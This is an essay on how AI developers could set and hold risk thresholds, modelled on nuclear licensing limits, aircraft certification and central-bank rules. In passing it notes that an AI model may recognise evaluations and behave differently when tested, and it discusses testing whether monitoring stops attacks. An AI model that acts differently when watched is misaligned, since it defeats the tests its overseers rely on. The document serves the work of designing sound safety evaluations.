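Anthropic's recommendations for the industry place the burden of proof on the developer rather than on outsiders. The developer should make a strong argument that people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its model or stealing it. But the company's own executives decide whether its argument is strong, so this requirement has force only if the developer also says what would make the argument fail, such as a saturated test, signs that the model recognised the evaluation, or an uplift estimate whose upper end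 is over the limit.

The test plan is easier to set in advance. A developer can specify how it will test a model it is about to finish training, even if it can't yet say how it will test models in 2028. Changing the plan late doesn't necessarily make the result less credible. Hong and colleagues changed a success criterion after their study had ended, but the result remained credible because they didn't yet know which participants had used AI.

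The middle position is weak on the default action. The best case for that position is Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 while the company was unsure whether they were needed. Anthropic later reported that it had been able to do this at reasonable cost, so the mistake was tolerable if the model was in fact harmless.

Uncertainty that justifies an easy precaution can make a much more demanding one impossible to sustain. Anthropic cites a RAND report which says that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Doubts are normal, so if a policy required that level of security whenever a developer had them, the developer would have to stop work indefinitely on the basis of evidence that might never improve. It would be under enormous pressure to declare that it had no doubts.

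A developer could deal with inconclusive tests by matching the evidence it requires to how disruptive each response would be. Doubt alone could be enough to require monitoring, restricted access and further tests, which the developer can reverse later. Halting development could require stronger evidence. The developer would describe that evidence beforehand and set a date by which it must either rule out the risk or explain to an outside reviewer why it is going ahead without doing so. This would stop the developer from treating an inconclusive test as permission to carry on unchanged, though it would not show how dangerous the model is.

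## Acceptance criteria in nuclear licensing

Nuclear power companies, like AI developers, analyse the safety of their own product and can lose a lot of money if the results are bad. In the United States, though, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an outside regulator that licenses reactors, decides which results are acceptable before the company starts its analysis. The NRC calls these standards acceptance criteria, and the numbers in some of the most important ones have not changed since 1974.

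### Limits for a reactor that loses its cooling water

A reactor's uranium fuel sits inside thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding, and water flowing past the tubes carries away the heat. The fuel keeps producing heat even after the reactor shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, an emergency system floods the core with more water. Because nobody can test this system by breaking a pipe in a working reactor, the applicant calculates what would happen for enough different breaks to be sure of including the worst one.

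The eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.46) currently sets five criteria that calculated cooling performance must meet.

| What the applicant calculates | Limit | Failure the limit is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Peak cladding temperature | 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) | Oxygen dissolves into the metal that is still sound and makes it brittle |
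| Cladding oxidation | 17% of the wall thickness at any point | Steam turns so much of the wall brittle that the tube shatters when cold water reaches it |
| Hydrogen from the cladding | 1% of what would form if all the cladding reacted | Hydrogen burns or explodes inside the containment building |
| Shape of the core | Still "amenable to cooling" | Fragments or swollen tubes block the water |
| Long-term cooling | Temperature stays acceptably low | The fuel overheats again later |

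The first two limits are proxies for the fourth. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis*, a study from Idaho National Laboratory, concludes that regulators developed them to ensure that water could still cool the core, and that they stated this goal separately to guard against failures they had not foreseen. An applicant therefore can't defend a blocked core by pointing out that its cladding stayed below 2,200 °F.

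Meeting the limits in a calculation does not guarantee that a real accident will stay within them. To leave a margin, regulators assumed in a separate rule on hydrogen that up to 5 percent of the cladding might oxidise, five times the amount in 10 CFR 50.46. About 45 percent oxidised in the Three Mile Island accident, according to the NRC.

### Where the numbers came from

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, published interim criteria in 1971. Critics of its reactor programme objected, and the commission held a public hearing that lasted about two years. *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) uses the hearing documents to work out how the commission had arrived at its limits.

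The oxidation limit came mainly from experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A researcher named Hobson heated cladding tubes in steam, dropped them into water, cut them into rings and crushed the rings. At 275 °F, roughly the temperature of the boiling water in a flooded core, the rings lost all ductility (the ability to bend without breaking) once brittle layers made up about 44 percent of the original wall. The commission's staff first proposed that figure as the limit, then replaced it with 17 percent oxidation, as calculated with the Baker-Just equation. This limit was easier to apply and somewhat stricter.

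The staff compared the 17 percent limit with other laboratories' results. In one set of six tests, two tubes shattered when water hit them, at about 19 and 30 percent oxidation. The other four survived, including one at about 21 percent. The limit was therefore just below the level at which tubes began to fail.

Hobson's ring tests also showed why a second limit was needed besides the one on oxidation. Rings heated to 2,400 °F were far more brittle than rings heated to 2,200 °F, even when the same thickness of apparently sound metal remained.

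Some tests suggested that the limits could be looser, because tubes in worse condition than the limits allowed often survived a sudden soaking. The commissioners found those tests reassuring but refused to base the limits on them. Nobody could list all the forces on a fuel rod during an accident, and the commissioners thought that cladding that could still bend had the best chance of surviving forces they had not anticipated. Hache and Chung think later experiments justified this caution. In one, a rod broke up at about 16 percent oxidation, apparently because the surrounding parts restrained it, although it had also exceeded 2,200 °F.

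### Better calculations against the same limits

The 1974 rule required applicants to use a calculation with prescribed, mostly pessimistic assumptions. By the 1980s, engineers could model an accident more realistically. A 1988 amendment kept the same limits but let applicants use a realistic model if they compared it with experiments, estimated its uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits.

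Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older method gives a peak temperature of 2,150 °F. A realistic model gives 1,700 °F, and the applicant adds 250 °F for uncertainty, which brings it to 1,950 °F. The margin below the 2,200 °F limit grows from 50 °F to 250 °F, and the applicant might use some of it to run the reactor at higher power. It benefits from better science without anyone reconsidering the limit.

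A company could abuse this freedom by adjusting its model until the answer improved, so the rule also covers changes to the model. At least once a year, the company must report every change or error that affects the calculated temperature. If the effect is more than 50 °F, it must report within 30 days. Smaller changes add up regardless of direction, so a correction that raises the temperature by 30 °F and another that lowers it by 30 °F count as 60 °F. If a corrected calculation breaks a limit, the company must propose immediate steps to comply.

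However, the oxidation limit depends partly on the method used to calculate oxidation. Hache and Chung point out that 17 percent was the right figure only for the Baker-Just equation. If the commission had used a more accurate equation, such as Cathcart-Pawel, the limit would have been lower, because that equation predicts less oxidation for the same exposure to steam. An applicant that switched to the more accurate equation but kept the 17 percent limit could therefore be allowed to damage its cladding more than the commission intended.

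### The long effort to revise the limits

The commission had set its limits using fresh cladding. Hydrogen also makes cladding brittle. Cladding absorbs it during normal use and can absorb more when a tube bursts in an accident. American and Japanese experiments published in the early 1980s showed that cladding with more than about 700 parts per million of hydrogen could become brittle with less than 17 percent oxidation. Power companies were also keeping fuel in reactors for longer, which can increase how much hydrogen the cladding absorbs.

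The official response took decades. In a transcript of an advisory committee meeting (NRC, 2008), a speaker said that research had firmly linked brittleness to hydrogen and that the agency was about to start changing the rule. The NRC proposed new criteria in March 2014 in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), and staff later drafted a final version that would have required applicants to account for hydrogen. In July 2026, the regulation still contained the 2,200 °F and 17 percent limits.

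According to an NRC document, the new thresholds are adequate only if applicants calculate oxidation with the Cathcart-Pawel equation, because the researchers behind the revision used it to analyse their data. Applicants would also have to show how much hydrogen their particular cladding absorbs, and the 2,200 °F limit would stay.

A petition described in an NRC notice would replace the agency's temperature and oxidation limits with a cap on the share of fuel rods that rupture, set at 1 percent for a small pipe break and 10 percent for a large one.

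The delay is a drawback of fixing a numerical limit in law, because a procedure that makes it hard for a company to loosen the limit can also make it hard for a regulator to tighten it, even when the regulator's own research supports the change.

### Criteria written into a licence

The cooling rule applies to a reactor's design, so someone also has to check that the company built the reactor it designed. Under 10 CFR Part 52, a company can get a single licence to build and operate a reactor, and the licence lists the "inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria" (ITAAC) that the finished plant must satisfy.

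The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia went through this process. Westinghouse, the reactor's designer, had submitted most of the criteria for Vogtle Unit 3 to the NRC for approval as part of a standard design. The NRC put them in the licence in February 2012, along with 56 specific to the site, for a total of 875.

The NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document* explains how the operator, Southern Nuclear, closed each item. The company did the required work, then sent the NRC a notice describing the work and explaining why the result met the criterion. NRC staff reviewed every notice and checked that it quoted the criterion word for word from the current licence. They rejected notices that merely said the plant had passed. Inspectors also checked a sample of the work, and Southern Nuclear had to resolve any problem they found with an item before closing it. For example, a special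 inspection by the NRC (2021) found apparent violations in the separation of electrical cables at Unit 3.

If new information undermined the reason for closing an item, Southern Nuclear had to tell the NRC and show that the plant still met the criterion, which might mean repeating the test. In July 2022, the company reported that it had completed every item, but it could not load fuel until the NRC had formally found that the plant met all the criteria.

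By then the number of items had fallen from 875 to 398. The NRC had let Southern Nuclear merge some items and remove duplicates, and it had also changed what some items required. The licence was on amendment 188.

### A wall that bulged

One criterion at Unit 3 required a gap of at least 4 inches between the nuclear island (the buildings that house the reactor and its safety equipment) and an adjacent annex, so that they wouldn't hit each other in an earthquake. In 2018, the NRC reduced the minimum to 3 inches and dropped a similar requirement for another neighbouring building (*Changes to the Building Gap Between the Nuclear Island and Adjacent Buildings*, 2018).

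After the walls were built, Southern Nuclear found that one bulged, leaving a gap of only 2 3/16 inches in places. In February 2020, it asked the NRC to lower the minimum gap to 2 1/16 inches along a 13-foot-high section, an eighth of an inch less than the gap it had measured. The company planned to load fuel later that year, according to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Intervention Petition and Terminating Proceeding)* (2020).

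Southern Nuclear missed its 3-inch criterion and then wanted a new one that fitted the result, much as the AI developer in the invented case raised its limit from four networks to six the day after the test. But Southern Nuclear did not ask to change the more basic requirement that the criterion served, which was that more than 1 inch remain between the buildings during the most severe earthquake the plant must withstand. In *Answer Opposing Petition to Intervene and Request for Hearing* (2020), the company cited an analysis showing that at least 1.32 inches would remain.

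Southern Nuclear also could not approve its own request. The NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2020) allowed 30 days for public comments and 60 for hearing requests. Because the gap was part of the certified design, the company needed an exemption as well as a licence amendment, and the NRC had to find that the change posed no undue risk to the public.

The process was less open than this suggests. A local group, the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League (2020), complained that the change would reduce safety margins and that the group had been denied documents the NRC staff relied on. *Unit 3 Auxiliary Building Wall 11 Seismic Gap Requirements* (2021) records that the NRC granted the amendment on 4 August 2020, while the group's request for a hearing was still pending. The NRC could do this because it had decided that the change involved no significant hazard. On 10 August,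 the licensing board ruled that the group was entitled to take part but had not raised an issue the board could hear. The commission upheld that ruling in December.

The 1-inch requirement makes the decision defensible, but the company calculated the remaining gap after the wall was finished, when a refusal of the amendment could have meant rebuilding it. Anyone reviewing such a request is under pressure to accept it. The NRC at least left a dated public record of the old criterion, the new one and the reasons for the change.

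### Faster licensing

The US government is trying to speed up reactor licensing. Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, set tight deadlines for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the agency has since changed several procedures.

The NRC's first major change to its reactor regulations under the order lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors. Applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and their own (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Another rule is meant to finish most contested hearings in about a year, partly by starting them before NRC staff finish their technical review. *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the standards for getting a licence stay the same. A third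 rule limits an independent committee of safety experts to reviewing new or safety-significant issues (*NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

These rules don't change the acceptance criteria, but they do change how much time and outside scrutiny go into applying them. That could matter because a reviewer with a deadline may interpret words like "acceptable" and "sufficient" differently. Larger changes may follow. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, July 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that may be the agency's most consequential licensing reform in a generation.

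### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI developers lack most of what makes the nuclear system work. Researchers could heat a tube and crush it to find out when it broke, but nobody can cause an epidemic to find out which virology score is too high. An AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which a fuel rod can't do. The NRC can refuse to let a plant load fuel, while at the major AI companies insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. And Vogtle's design was stable enough that a list of criteria, with amendments, stayed useful for ten years, whereas AI developers release new models every few weeks.

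The limits were precise, but the physics behind them was still incomplete in 1973. The commissioners did not know all the forces on a fuel rod, and they overlooked the effect of hydrogen. They dealt with the unknown forces by choosing a property that would help in almost any accident. A developer could similarly avoid having to predict the attack by basing its criterion on an ability that almost any attacker would need from the model, such as diagnosing why an experiment failed. This would work only until models acquired that ability, after which the developer would need other evidence.

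The separation of limits from methods carries over more easily. A developer can improve its elicitation or grading while keeping its threshold, but it has to check that the threshold still means the same thing under the new method. A stricter grading rubric, like the one that apparently lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift score, makes an unchanged limit easier to stay under. To detect this, the developer could score the same model with both rubrics and publish the difference. As in the cooling rule, it could add up the sizes of successive changes so that increases and decreases don't cancel out.

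Developers could also adopt the duty to reopen closed items. If someone found a prompt or tool that made a model much more capable than it had seemed in testing, the developer would have to show that its rule-out still held or withdraw the rule-out. At Vogtle, this duty ended when the NRC made its final finding and the criteria stopped being requirements. For an AI model, the duty would have to continue after release, because many more people then start looking for better ways to use the model.

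## Certification criteria for new aircraft types

Reactor limits from 1974 remained usable for decades because reactors changed slowly. Aircraft makers, by contrast, bring new materials, batteries or software into almost every new type, so a regulator has to set criteria for features its existing rules may not cover. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies the general rules in force when the manufacturer applies for approval and writes extra ones for whatever is new.

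### Which rules apply, and for how long

The FAA approves a new design by issuing a type certificate. The requirements the design must meet are called its certification basis. Under the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, these are normally the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies, plus any special conditions the FAA adds. The manufacturer can follow a later amendment instead, but it must then also follow any other amendment the FAA finds directly related.

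An application to certify a large airliner is valid for five years, unless the FAA agrees at the outset that the project needs longer. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can apply again under the current rules or ask for an extension. With an extension, it must meet the rules in force on a date no more than five years before it receives the certificate. For example, a company that applied in January 2020 and received its certificate in January 2027 would have to meet the rules of January 2022 or later. This lets manufacturers design to a stable set of rules while preventing new aircraft from being certified under very old ones.

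An AI developer could similarly freeze its criteria when it starts training a model and let them expire if it hasn't released the model by a set date. Five years would be far too long, but a few months might work.

FAA engineers use issue papers to record whether existing rules cover a new design feature and to track the questions it raises. If the rules don't cover the feature, the FAA writes special conditions, which are binding requirements meant to provide the same level of safety as the existing rules. If a design doesn't literally comply with a rule but is just as safe for other reasons, the FAA can make an equivalent-safety finding. Manufacturers could use such a finding to follow proposed rules on safety analysis that the FAA had not yet adopted, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

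### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators also set numerical limits on how often equipment may fail, and the limits get stricter as the consequences get worse. In the guidance Boeing used for its 787, a catastrophic failure, which normally destroys the aircraft and kills many people, must occur less than once per billion flight hours. A hazardous failure, which greatly reduces safety margins and may kill or seriously injure a few people, must occur less than once per 10 million flight hours. Milder failures, classed as major or minor, have looser limits.

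A failure rate of one per billion flight hours is too low to confirm by flying. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. Manufacturers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. But if one fault can disable both systems, the true rate could be thousands of times higher.

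AI developers don't have failure rates for the parts of a model, so they can't calculate the probability of a failure as aircraft manufacturers do. They can still follow aircraft certification in requiring stronger evidence to rule out a risk when the possible harm is greater.

### A wing that broke at 145 percent

An aircraft's limit load is the greatest load that engineers expect it to meet in service. Its structure must also support an ultimate load, usually 1.5 times the limit load (Sieker, 2012, *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*). *Static testing of a A400M complete structure* describes how engineers check this on the ground. They load the airframe to its limit load, then to 1.5 times that load, and finally until something breaks, to see how much margin is left.

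Airbus ran this test on the A380's wing in France in February 2006. The wing carried the limit load but broke at 145 percent of it, according to AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?*. That was 3.3 percent short of the ultimate load.

*Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (AIN, 2006) reported that Airbus officials conceded the wing might need "some slight improvements". The following month Noel Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company, insisted that nobody would repeat the test. He told reporters that the company had enough evidence to prove the wing was good, perhaps with minor local reinforcement, according to FlightGlobal.

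Airbus proposed to meet the existing requirement with other evidence and, if necessary, a stronger structure, rather than asking for the limit to be lowered to 1.45. European and US regulators later certified the aircraft. The press reports date from before that decision, so they include Airbus's case for the wing but not the regulators' reasons for accepting it.

Airbus's argument had some merit. The test had shown where the wing broke and at what load, and engineers understand fairly well how extra metal at a weak point affects strength. But manufacturers break wings because their calculations might be wrong, and this wing had just proved weaker than required. Forgeard also had an obvious interest in avoiding a retest. FlightGlobal reported that Airbus later loaded the A350's wing past 1.5 times the maximum expected load in a test.

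If the AI developer in the ransomware case required fewer than four captured networks and its model captured exactly four, following Airbus's example would mean recording a failure, keeping the limit unchanged, and strengthening the model's safeguards or restricting access to it. The developer would have a much weaker case than Airbus for skipping the retest, because nobody knows how much more real harm a model that captures four networks would do than one that captures three, and training a model to refuse more requests has less predictable effects than thickening a wing. The developer should therefore test the changed system again, on fresh networks and on enough of them that the system is unlikely to pass by luck.

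### A battery with its own rules

In 2004, Boeing told the FAA that it wanted to permanently install rechargeable lithium-ion batteries in the 787, which it expected to be the first large airliner to have them. The existing rules covered older kinds of battery, so the FAA published nine requirements in its *Special Conditions* (2007), nearly four years before it certified the aircraft.

The conditions covered the right danger. The second condition required a design that would "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". This is thermal runaway, in which a battery cell heats itself until it vents gas or catches fire. A pilots' union asked the FAA to also require a way for the crew to put out a battery fire. The FAA left the conditions unchanged, replying that they were meant to prevent such fires.

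In January 2013, a battery caught fire on a 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery on another 787 vented during a flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the US 787 fleet.

Boeing had predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The worldwide fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second cell vented, so the observed rate was more than 380 times the prediction. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three events in under 250,000 hours, a rate still at least 120 times the prediction.

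#### Why the analysis was wrong

The prediction came from the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, which had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use and knew of no failures among them. The amount of data may have been enough, since 14,000 cells running for a year would accumulate more than 120 million hours. But the NTSB found no documented comparison of how the industrial and aircraft cells would be used. Only the aircraft cells, for example, would go through repeated changes in altitude.

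Boeing also assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would not set off the others. It relied on a single test from 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through a cell and the neighbouring cells grew warmer but did not vent. GS Yuasa used a preproduction battery, did not ground it as it would be on the aircraft, and did not test it at its maximum operating temperature of 158 °F. When investigators ran a similar test at that temperature after the Boston fire, thermal runaway spread to every cell.

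The special conditions should have exposed this assumption. But according to the NTSB, Boeing and FAA representatives testified that they had thought the second condition applied only to failures that caused venting with smoke and fire. Boeing incorrectly believed that only overcharging could cause such a failure, which narrowed its work on the condition mostly to preventing overcharging.

No certification document linked each condition to the assumptions behind it and the tests that would check those assumptions. The NTSB thinks reviewers would probably have noticed, with those links, that nobody planned to test what happens when a cell is forced into thermal runaway.

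The FAA could also have guarded against an error in the predicted failure rate. A former FAA engineer told the House Transportation Committee that a colleague had proposed enclosing the batteries in steel during certification. FAA managers left the decision to Boeing employees authorised to act on the agency's behalf, who decided that the batteries complied without one. After the fires, the FAA required a steel enclosure that vents outside the aircraft, which protects passengers even if the predicted failure rate is wrong again.

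#### Writing criteria for an unfamiliar AI capability

A developer facing a new kind of AI capability can do as the FAA did and describe the outcome it wants to prevent before it understands every way that outcome could happen. But it also needs to name the test that would reveal the danger and have someone outside the project check that the test covers the whole requirement. Otherwise, staff can narrow the requirement to the failures they already expect.

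The test should force the failure where possible. If a developer's case for safety depends on its model refusing dangerous requests, testers can use a version that complies and check whether monitoring still stops the attack. They should also test the system that customers will get. Ruling out a risk by testing an earlier, weaker snapshot of a model has the same flaw as a nail test on a preproduction battery. A clean record from older models is no better as evidence than GS Yuasa's record with industrial cells, unless the developer can show that people will use the new model in similar ways.

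Some assumptions will remain impossible to check. In such cases, the draft FAA guidance that Boeing used called for "extra conservatism" in the analysis or the design. For an AI model, this could mean releasing it first to a small group of vetted users, so that an error in the assessment does less damage.

### A system that outgrew its safety assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX was a redesign of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. For redesigns, the FAA can sometimes let a manufacturer follow older rules and leave unaffected parts of the aircraft unassessed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined this process in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the procedure for changed aircraft, which handled separate changes well but did not adequately address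 their cumulative effects.

One change was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing designed it for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing. Boeing also raised the maximum tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, more than the original safety assessment had specified, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

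Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the tail by 0.27 degrees a second, so the tail would move only a little over 1 degree in that time. With the new maximum of 2.5 degrees, a single activation could continue for more than nine seconds, and MCAS could activate again after the pilots corrected it. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, found that Boeing's simulator tests had never included the full 2.5-degree movement.

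Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", one level below "hazardous", so it didn't require the more rigorous failure analyses that hazardous and catastrophic failures do. Such an analysis could have drawn attention to MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. A misaligned sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019.

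The international panel concluded that the safety assessments were "not consistently updated" as the design changed. The KNKT refers to an updated analysis that never reached the relevant safety document, so Boeing may have reconsidered the risk internally. FAA flight-test staff knew that MCAS had been made more powerful, but key certification engineers did not, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and Boeing did not list MCAS among them, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, while the Boeing organisation authorised to act for the FAA had about 1,500.

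#### When a changed model needs new criteria

AI developers often build new models on old ones, and can give an existing model more tools, permissions or computing time without changing its name. A change that looks small can matter a great deal, as AISI found when it raised the token budget in its cyber tests.

A developer can prepare for this by listing the assumptions behind each rule-out, such as the model's tools, its token budget, its safeguards and who may use it. Any change that breaks one of these assumptions would reopen the rule-out. The developer should compare the current system with the one it last fully assessed, so that small updates can't add up unnoticed. Someone outside the product team should decide whether a change is significant.

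Full testing after every update would be impractical for a company that updates its products weekly. With a list of assumptions, the company can screen most updates quickly and run full tests only on updates that violate an assumption.

Sometimes a change to a model will make the old test inadequate. If a developer has measured how much its model helps a human attacker and then gives the model tools to run attacks alone, repeating the uplift trial would not measure the new danger. The developer would need a criterion for what the model can do without a human, and should write it before testing the model with the new tools.

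## Rules, discretion and escape clauses in economics

Southern Nuclear and Boeing had to satisfy a regulator when their results or designs did not fit the existing criteria. A central bank, like an AI developer, can usually drop a threshold it has published for its own decisions without asking anyone. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when policymakers do better by giving up some of that freedom, and how they can allow for emergencies without taking all of it back.

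### Plans that stop being the best choice

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained why a sensible policymaker can get bad results by making the best choice each time. They called this inconsistency, and economists now call it time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when the policymaker makes it, but the policymaker no longer prefers it when the time comes to act.

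Suppose a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain. If everyone believed it would never build levees, nobody would want to live there. But once people have built houses, levees are worth the cost. People foresee this and build, and the government ends up paying for levees it never wanted. A law against building on the flood plain would have been cheaper.

Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a useful product, the public gains if the government cancels the patent and lets others copy it. But if the government were known to do this, people would soon invent less.

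The government in these examples is unbiased and well informed, so the problem differs from the motivated reasoning that Kunda described. The government correctly picks the best action given what people have already done, but people did those things because they predicted its choice. Kydland and Prescott therefore recommended rules simple enough that anyone could see when they were not followed, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only two years after Congress passes them.

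### A central bank's temptation to inflate

Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) developed it into what became the standard account of why central banks allow too much inflation. The version below is close to the one in the economist Maurice Obstfeld's lecture notes, *Issues in Monetary Policy*.

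Workers and firms first agree on wages, based on the inflation they expect. Then something unexpected happens to the economy, such as a jump in the oil price. The central bank sees this shock and chooses the inflation rate. Output is

y = π − πᵉ + ε

where y is the percentage by which output is above or below its normal level, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they set wages, and ε is the shock. Shocks average zero and have variance σ², so σ is their typical size. Inflation above what people expected raises output because it makes labour cheaper for firms.

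The bank tries to minimise a loss:

L = π² + λ(y − k)²

The first term is the loss from inflation. The second is the loss from missing the bank's output target, which is k percent above normal because taxes and other distortions hold normal output down. λ is the weight the bank puts on output relative to inflation.

Under discretion, the bank takes expected inflation as given and picks the π with the lowest loss:

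π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε) / (1 + λ)

People know that the bank will do this. They can't predict the shock, but they know it averages zero, so they expect inflation of πᵉ = λ(πᵉ + k) / (1 + λ), which simplifies to πᵉ = λk. Putting this back into the first two equations gives

π = λk − λε / (1 + λ) and y = ε / (1 + λ)

Inflation averages λk, but output averages zero, as it would without inflation. The bank keeps trying to push output above normal, but fails on average because people have already allowed for the attempt in their wages.

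Now suppose a law requires zero inflation whatever happens. People expect zero inflation, so the bias disappears, but the bank can no longer soften shocks, and output is y = ε. The average losses are:

- Discretion: λ(1 + λ)k² + λσ² / (1 + λ)
- Fixed rule: λk² + λσ²

Discretion has the lower loss only when σ² > (1 + λ)k², that is, when the shocks are large compared with the temptation.

For example, if λ is 0.5 and k is 2, inflation averages 1 percent under discretion, and discretion is better than the rule only if σ² is more than 6. If typical shocks are 2 percent of output, σ² is 4 and the rule is better, with an average loss of 4.0 compared with 4.3 under discretion. If they are 3 percent, σ² is 9 and discretion is better, with an average loss of 6.0 compared with 6.5 under the rule. When a bad shock of 3 percent hits, a central bank with discretion lets inflation rise to 2 percent and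 output falls by 2 percent. Under the rule, output falls by 3 percent.

### How far the model applies to AI developers

In an AI company, k resembles the commercial pressure to release a model, and σ² resembles how far new evidence could move the right threshold. On this reading, a developer should bind itself tightly where the pressure is strong and the evidence is settled, and leave itself more room where the science is changing quickly. Frontier AI has both strong pressure and fast-changing evidence, and nobody can measure the two in common units, so a developer can't use the inequality to choose between rules and discretion.

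The economic model's mechanism also differs from anything in AI testing. The central bank gains nothing on average because people expect the inflation it creates, whereas a developer that loosens its threshold gains by getting to release its model. The result that nobody gains applies to AI developers only if rivals respond by loosening their own thresholds, which leaves every developer in the same competitive position as before, with more dangerous models on the market.

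The bank in the model also has the same goals as society, whereas an AI developer keeps the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the harm. This ordinary conflict of interest is a good reason to restrict the developer's discretion, but it would exist even if nobody formed any expectations. The model also assumes that the bank observes each shock exactly, while a developer has to interpret ambiguous evidence.

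The flood plain example is a closer parallel. If a developer announces a launch date, signs up customers and rents computing capacity before it has tested a model, a later delay becomes much more expensive. When the test goes badly, the developer may sincerely believe that releasing the model is the lesser evil. It can avoid some of the added cost of delay by making its contracts conditional on the test results.

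### Between a fixed rule and full discretion

In the model, the ideal policy is a formula that responds to shocks and ignores the temptation: π = −λε / (1 + λ). Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, explain why a central bank can't simply adopt it. Nobody can write down beforehand how to respond to wars, financial panics or "horizon-expanding inventions". Outsiders would also struggle to check whether the bank was following a complicated formula that it kept revising. Even if they could check, the bank would be tempted to depart from the formula once people had set their wages. Economists have therefore looked for arrangements that get some of the ideal policy's benefit.

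In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. People expect less inflation under such a banker, which lowers actual inflation. But the banker also responds more weakly to large shocks, so Rogoff concluded that the banker's dislike of inflation should be strong but not unlimited.

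Flood and Isard proposed that a central bank follow a simple rule in normal times and be allowed to break it in abnormal ones, but face a penalty each time it does, such as hostile questioning by legislators. If the penalty is the right size, the bank breaks the rule only for large shocks. People then expect less inflation even in the periods when the bank does break the rule, because when they set their wages, they thought the bank would probably follow it.

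Susanne Lohmann combined the two ideas in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*. In her model, a government appoints a conservative central banker but can dismiss the banker if it accepts some loss. In an extreme crisis, the banker responds to the shock as the government wants, knowing that the government would otherwise accept that loss and dismiss the banker.

The table applies these ideas to the numerical case above, with a λ of 0.2 for the conservative banker. The override row uses Flood and Isard's formula for how large a shock should be before the bank breaks the rule, assuming that shocks are spread evenly over a range and that the bank breaks the rule only when it should.

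| Policy | Average inflation | Average loss, σ = 2 | Average loss, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 1% | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Zero inflation, no exceptions | 0% | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Conservative central banker | 0.4% | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Zero inflation, with an override for large shocks | 0.3% to 0.4% | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Ideal formula | 0% | 3.3 | 5.0 |

The conservative banker and the override both do better than a strict rule or full discretion, whichever size of shock is typical. That is useful when nobody knows how much the evidence will change, as in AI. But the bank uses the override often in these figures. In the first case, it breaks the rule for shocks of more than about 2.3 percent of output, which happen 35 percent of the time. In the second, it does so for shocks of more than about 2.4 percent, which happen 53 percent of the time.

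An AI company could copy Lohmann's arrangement by having someone more cautious than its chief executive give the verdict on a model. The board could overrule that person only by a vote, and it would have to publish the vote and its reasons.

#### When an escape clause invites a crisis

The override figures assume that people expect the bank to break the rule only when it should. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) shows what can happen when they expect something else, using the case of a government that promises to keep its exchange rate fixed but can devalue in a crisis if it accepts some political damage.

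If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages to protect themselves. At the old exchange rate, those wages make the country's firms uncompetitive, and unemployment rises. The government is then willing to accept the political damage of devaluing after a much smaller shock, so it devalues more often, as the workers expected.

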